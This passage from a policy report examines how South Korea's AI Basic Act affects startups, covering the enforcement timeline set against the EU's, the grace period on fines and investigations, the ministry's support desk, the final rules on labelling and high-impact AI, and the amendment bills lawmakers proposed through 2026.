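Lee Hae-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, asked at the 2025 forum what Korea would gain by enforcing its law before the EU enforced its own. Most of the EU's duties were not due until August 2026. Kim Kyung-man, at the same forum, and Lee Seong-yeob, in December, spoke as if the EU had already delayed its rules further. That delay became law only in the summer of 2026, according to Song Tae-seop (2026) in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*.

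Europe postponed its high-risk rules, but the duties to identify chatbots and label AI output applied from 2 August 2026 as planned, as Lee Kwang-wook explains. The dates compare as follows:

| Type of duty | Korea | Korea under Hwang's bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI and labelling its output | January 2026 | January 2029 | August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk or high-impact systems, such as those for hiring and credit | January 2026 | January 2029 | December 2027 |
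| High-risk or high-impact AI inside regulated products | January 2026 | January 2029 | August 2028 |

The European delay supports the critics' case on high-impact AI. Korean companies in hiring or lending may face duties almost two years before European ones. For startups that only have to label generative AI, the difference was about six months. Under Hwang's bill, Korea's duties would have started later than the EU's in all three areas, and almost two and a half years later for labelling.

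The Korean rules are also lighter. The EU can fine companies up to 7% of their global turnover for the worst breaches, while Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won. Most high-impact duties in Korea depend on a company's own assessment, so a Korean startup could start earlier than a European one and still have less to do. A delay also doesn't make the eventual duties cheap. Song cites an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system in the EU.

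### Whether founders would leave

Some people in industry shared Lee Ki-dae's concern about founders leaving. One official told The Korea Times that strict rules would encourage companies to launch services overseas first. Industry observers said more Korean AI startups were considering Japan, where regulation is softer and largely voluntary. An executive at a global platform company told Korea JoongAng Daily that the company would probably delay launching services in Korea.

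These were predictions and anonymous accounts, with no count of companies that had moved. A startup that moved abroad would still have to comply with the Act unless it stopped serving Korean users, because the Act also covers foreign companies. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch AI services in Korea.

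The warning is more convincing for companies whose customers are mostly overseas. They could build and test a product elsewhere and bring it to Korea later. The ministry might also struggle to reach small foreign competitors that have no local agent, so a startup that stays in Korea could face closer enforcement than a rival abroad.

However, customers and investment can draw a company abroad even when the rules there are stricter, so overseas expansion doesn't prove that a company is leaving to escape Korean regulation. Lunit, a Korean medical AI company, supplies about 10,000 medical institutions in 65 countries, according to KoreaTechDesk's February 2026 account of Korean AI exporters, and has to satisfy American and European medical regulators to do so.

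### The people affected by AI

Startups and their allies mostly discussed the burden the Act would place on companies. KoreaTechDesk reported that civil-society groups argued the Act did too little to protect citizens. These groups and the National Human Rights Commission had opposed the earlier "allow first" principle.

In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on the AI Basic Act's limits in social security, Yang Seung-yeop described the Act as a mixture of Europe's emphasis on basic rights and America's emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry.

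The clearest example is the ministry's definition of "user", which leaves job applicants with little direct protection from hiring tools. Sangchul Park, who argued for postponing the Act, also pointed out this gap. Clearer standards could therefore mean stronger duties if they favoured applicants.

In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues proposed treating AI as high-impact if it heavily influences how employers assign jobs, allocate tasks or manage staff (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Their bill would bring more startups under the Act's most demanding duties.

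Postponement would also have had a downside for the public, because Hwang's bill would have let companies supply realistic AI-generated video without the Act's labels until 2029. The harm would have been limited because private individuals make most deepfakes, though the labelling duty does cover the companies whose tools they use. Startup Alliance's proposal to vary labelling by risk could have spared ordinary creative work while keeping that protection.

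## How the government and the National Assembly responded

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned, and the National Assembly did not postpone any of the law's requirements. The ministry suspended fines and almost all investigations for at least a year. It also changed some of the standards startups had complained about, but had still not issued two of the notices that tell companies how to comply by late October 2026.

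### From the draft decree to the final rules

In April 2025 the ministry planned to finalise the enforcement decree by the end of June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. It missed that date and presented a first draft on 8 September to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy. On 17 September it published the draft for comment, along with two draft notices (detailed rules that rank below the decree) and five draft guidelines.

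The formal consultation ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December. The ministry announced it in *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying it had kept regulation to the necessary minimum and avoided duplicating other laws. Two days after the consultation closed, the ministry named five issues that had drawn many comments. They included labelling, safety, the duties of different types of business, and the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025).

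The final decree came out on 21 January 2026. The ministry published its labelling guideline the same day, Digital Today reported, and the full set was available by the 22nd. Companies therefore had at most a day between seeing the final rules and having to follow them. The ministry also planned to start a task force in February to review possible changes to the Act and the guidelines, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

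### The grace period

The grace period lasts at least one year from 22 January 2026. It covers fines, fact-finding investigations and, according to Shin & Kim, correction orders. The duties still apply, so a company that fails to label its output is breaking the law even if the ministry takes no action.

The ministry has kept the right to investigate in extremely exceptional cases. Its examples are deaths, human-rights violations and, in Digital Today's account, damage to the nation. Because these are only examples, the ministry has some discretion over what counts as exceptional.

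The suspension of fines appears to be ministry policy, not part of the statute. At his confirmation hearing as science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG AI Research, supported writing a suspension into the law (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). But published summaries of the amendment the Assembly passed that December mention no such clause. If the ministry created the grace period on its own authority, it can probably end it without an Assembly vote.

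The government made the offer in stages:

| Date | Fines | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Bae supports suspending them | No commitment reported |
| 17 September 2025 | Suspended for at least a year | Still possible, as are correction orders |
| 29 October 2025 | No change | Bae says the government is considering a suspension |
| 12 November 2025 | At least a year, with the exact length open to comment | Draft decree lets the ministry decline some investigations |
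| 21 January 2026 | Suspended for at least a year | Suspended for at least a year, with exceptions |

Startup Alliance published its survey on 3 December 2025, eleven weeks after The Asia Business Daily reported the one-year suspension of fines, so the survey cannot have caused that concession. Five weeks before the survey came out, Bae had also raised the idea of suspending investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. When Startup Alliance warned in December that deferring investigations would not remove the risk, it was criticising an idea the government had already raised. The survey may have helped turn that idea into a firm decision, but the minister was already leaning towards it.

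Startups had objected to investigations much earlier, at a meeting with the ministry in April 2025. One representative said that a malicious complaint could destroy a startup by forcing it to divert staff to the investigation. The ministry offered to put exceptions in the decree, and participants asked for specific criteria. The November draft allowed the ministry to decline to investigate if it already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for improper purposes. The second exception addressed malicious complaints, though a company might still have to show that a complaint was malicious.

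Hwang Jeonga, who had proposed in April that the duties be postponed, asked in October for a three-year suspension of fines and investigations for startups and venture companies. The government offered a suspension of at least one year, but for companies of every size. Naver and foreign AI developers therefore benefit too, although Bae had justified the concession by citing the burden on startups.

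Others thought the government had conceded too much. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, titled his opinion article on the September draft *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. In July 2026, Seungmin Helen Lee wrote for the Stimson Center that the grace period removed the consequences of breaking the law. She recommended phasing in enforcement with higher fines instead of extending the grace period.

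### The support desk

The ministry opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect and runs it through KOSA, the software industry's trade association. Its staff include experts from the AI Safety Institute and the National Information Society Agency, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026). Companies can ask which duties apply to them and how to meet them, and the desk publishes guidance on specific cases on its website.

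The desk received about 13 online enquiries a week up to late September 2026. Enquiries were most often about labelling and notification, followed by whether a system was high-impact AI (117 enquiries, or 25%), Cho reported. The published figures do not show how many startups the desk has helped, because they do not separate startups from large companies and several enquiries may have come from the same firm.

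Some startups did not want to use the support channel. In January 2026 a startup representative told The Asia Business Daily that having a support channel was very different from submitting documents, adding, "The smaller the company, the harder it is." A startup would have to describe its technology, which may be its main asset, to the ministry that also enforces the Act.

The ministry had tried to address this concern in advance by promising to keep consultations confidential and by allowing anonymous ones. Anonymity works for general questions, such as where to put a label in an app, but it is less useful to a company that wants a formal ruling on whether its product is high-impact, because the application must include a description of the service and other documents.

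In November 2025 the ministry also said it would seek funding to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. That could help a startup that wants to sell to public bodies, but it would do less for a company whose only duty is to label AI output.

### What became of the four recommendations

Startup Alliance's December report contained four recommendations for the decree. The ministry had already addressed parts of them in the draft, so comparing them with the final rules shows where the two sides agreed or differed, but not how much influence the organisation had.

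| Recommendation | Draft decree, November 2025 | Final rules, January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete criteria and realistic procedures for high-impact AI | General factors, such as the severity and frequency of risks; a ruling normally within 30 days | Systems fall outside the category if a person takes part in the final decision | Notice on companies' duties still not issued in October |
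| Labelling that varies with media and risk | Visible or machine-readable marks, with stricter rules for deepfakes | Simpler labelling for output that stays inside a service | Bills on minor editing and on who must label |
| A computing-power threshold based on the AI model | 10²⁶ operations for a system, with room for further criteria | Same threshold, plus state-of-the-art technology and broad risk | Notice on safety duties still not issued in October |
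| Recognition that regulatory risk would remain | Fines suspended; grounds for declining an investigation | Most investigations suspended too | No extension announced by early November |

Startups gained most from how the ministry interprets "high-impact AI." If a lender's staff make the final decision on each loan, for example, the ministry considers the AI controllable and does not classify it as high-impact. This helps explain why hardly any products qualified in January 2026.

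The exclusion is still ambiguous, since an employee who approves every recommendation in a few seconds also takes part in the decision. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant effect". He wanted the government to settle the question in the statute or another binding regulation instead of leaving it to a notice. The ruling procedure offers certainty, but a startup might wait two months for an answer because the draft allowed the ministry to extend the 30-day period once.

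The final labelling rules came close to what Startup Alliance requested. A game company can put a notice on the login screen or mark its characters as AI, and a webtoon maker can use an invisible watermark.

However, critics told Cho that the requirement to also give users a separate notice made invisible watermarks almost pointless. Startup Alliance's April 2026 paper on labelling found broad support for the aim of the duty but continuing concern about its scope and who was responsible. The paper attributed the concern to how services are built, not just to companies failing to understand the law.

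Responsibility for disclosing AI use had come up at the April 2025 meeting. One participant described a startup that supplies AI editing software to a film production company. The startup would have to tell the production company about the AI, but the production company would not have to tell its audience. Startups wanted the duty to fall on the service provider closest to the end user. In this example, the final rules left the duty with the startup because the production company counts as a user.

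The computing-power threshold changed little. The ministry's descriptions still refer to systems and do not make clear how it would count a product that combines several models.

The ministry did more to address regulatory risk than it had in November by suspending most investigations, but it could not tell companies for certain what would happen afterwards. A startup launching a product in late 2026 has to design it for a time when the ministry may be enforcing the law in full.

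Large companies were also dissatisfied with the standards. On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, said it had sent the ministry 19 requests for changes, as Park Dong-hae (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. The federation wanted the government to quickly finish the two notices, on high-impact AI and on safety for very large systems, which the ministry had put out for comment in March and July respectively.

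Several of the federation's other requests would also affect startups. The federation feared that the definition of generative AI could cover software that only calculates a score or a probability, and wanted to limit it to AI meant to create content such as text, pictures or video. It also wanted to require developers to give information on risks and user protection to the companies that build on their models. Developers currently only have to make an effort to do so, so a startup using another firm's model has no reliable way to get this information.

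### The amended Act

The Assembly's first amendment to the Act gave startups money and customers but did not reduce their duties. It passed on 30 December 2025, according to Shin & Kim, or a day later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Some parts took effect with the original Act in January 2026, and the rest took effect on 21 July, together with a revised decree.

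Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. Under the draft revised decree, KOSA, the association that runs the support desk, would confirm that a product uses AI. Lee Kwang-wook points out that this check is separate from the ministry's ruling on high-impact AI. A startup selling a hiring tool to a public agency might therefore need both.

The amendment also lets ministries use the government's venture capital fund of funds, which invests in private funds, to support AI startups. It provides a legal basis for AI research institutes and for helping people pay for AI services. The draft decree extended that help to jobseekers, women returning to work and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region, among others.

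These measures could offset some compliance costs for a startup that wins a public contract or an investment, but they don't help a founder who cannot tell whether a product is high-impact. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), published the day the changes took effect, reported that industry was still unhappy about the criteria.

### Nine bills in six weeks

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine more bills to amend the Act. By 7 August seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment, Ahn Se-jun reported. The bills pull in different directions:

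| Sponsor | Date | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | 25 June | Companies must set limits on what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems |
| Lee Hun-gi, Democratic Party | 26 June | Developers may use training data that is not personal information |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | 8 July | Minor AI editing needs no label |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | 21 July | Public bodies must review the security of AI before using it and control its access to their systems |
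| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | 26 July | AI developers and service companies have different labelling duties |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | 3 August | The state can designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable, and Jeon Jong-deok's bill would expand the category of high-impact AI to include AI used to manage workers. None of the bills that Ahn Se-jun describes would postpone the existing duties or lengthen the grace period.

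Kim Woo-young's bill would help startups that make editing tools. It would exempt background generation, colour correction and other uses from labelling if they do not substantially change the material or meaning the user supplied. Kim argued that a uniform label for simple corrections did not fit the way people create things, according to The Asia Business Daily. The bill also contains exemptions for cultural products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026). Companies would still have to decide when an edit becomes substantial.

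Ahn Cheol-soo's bill could both help and hurt startups. It would require developers to add machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models to add labels people can recognise. A startup using another firm's model would no longer need to work out how to embed a watermark, but it could lose the option of relying on an invisible mark plus a single notice, which a webtoon or design company might prefer. A bill dividing the duty in this way was still before the committee in late September.

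Kim Hyun's bill could add work for many small companies, since a startup can build an agent (software that carries out tasks for a user) on someone else's model. Kim Sung-won's bill targets the most capable models and would probably affect few startups directly. Its sponsors argued that powerful new models had made threats to national security real and that the Act lacked an adequate system for dealing with them.

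### The decision of 6 November

The National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation on 6 November 2026. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or their detailed rules before proposing a separate law, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The main exception is defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. The committee also allowed for separate laws where industry needs them quickly, for example on AI data centres.

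The committee was responding to a surge of bills that mentioned AI. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Startups have trouble keeping track of that many proposals, and overlapping laws could subject the same product to several sets of rules.

The committee wants to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties, which is close to what Startup Alliance requested on high-impact AI and labelling. The framework also allows for rapid legislation if misuse of AI threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. Supporters of stricter rules for agents or powerful models could use that exception to defend their bills.

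The framework guides ministries when they write or amend laws, and the committee will monitor whether they follow it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it binds the Assembly, where individual lawmakers introduced all nine of the summer's bills. The framework sets no date for finishing the two notices and includes no decision on the grace period.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

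No fine or fact-finding investigation under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is expected during a grace period and is weak evidence of whether companies are complying. The ministry could also have made informal enquiries without announcing them.

There does not seem to be a later count of how many startups comply. In July 2026, the Stimson Center was still using Startup Alliance's December 2025 survey, and described 98% of the startups as not feeling ready. The support desk's figures count questions, which don't show whether a company complies, because it may ask when it is preparing carefully or when it has only just discovered the law.

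The ministry has not publicly decided whether to extend the grace period. Because the period is set at "at least one year", fines and ordinary investigations could resume as early as 22 January 2027, but the ministry does not have to resume them then. In July the Stimson Center treated an extension as an open question, and in late October Park Dong-hae still said only that the period would last at least a year. In early December, seven weeks before the earliest end date, startups again did not know how strictly the ministry would enforce the law in the new year.
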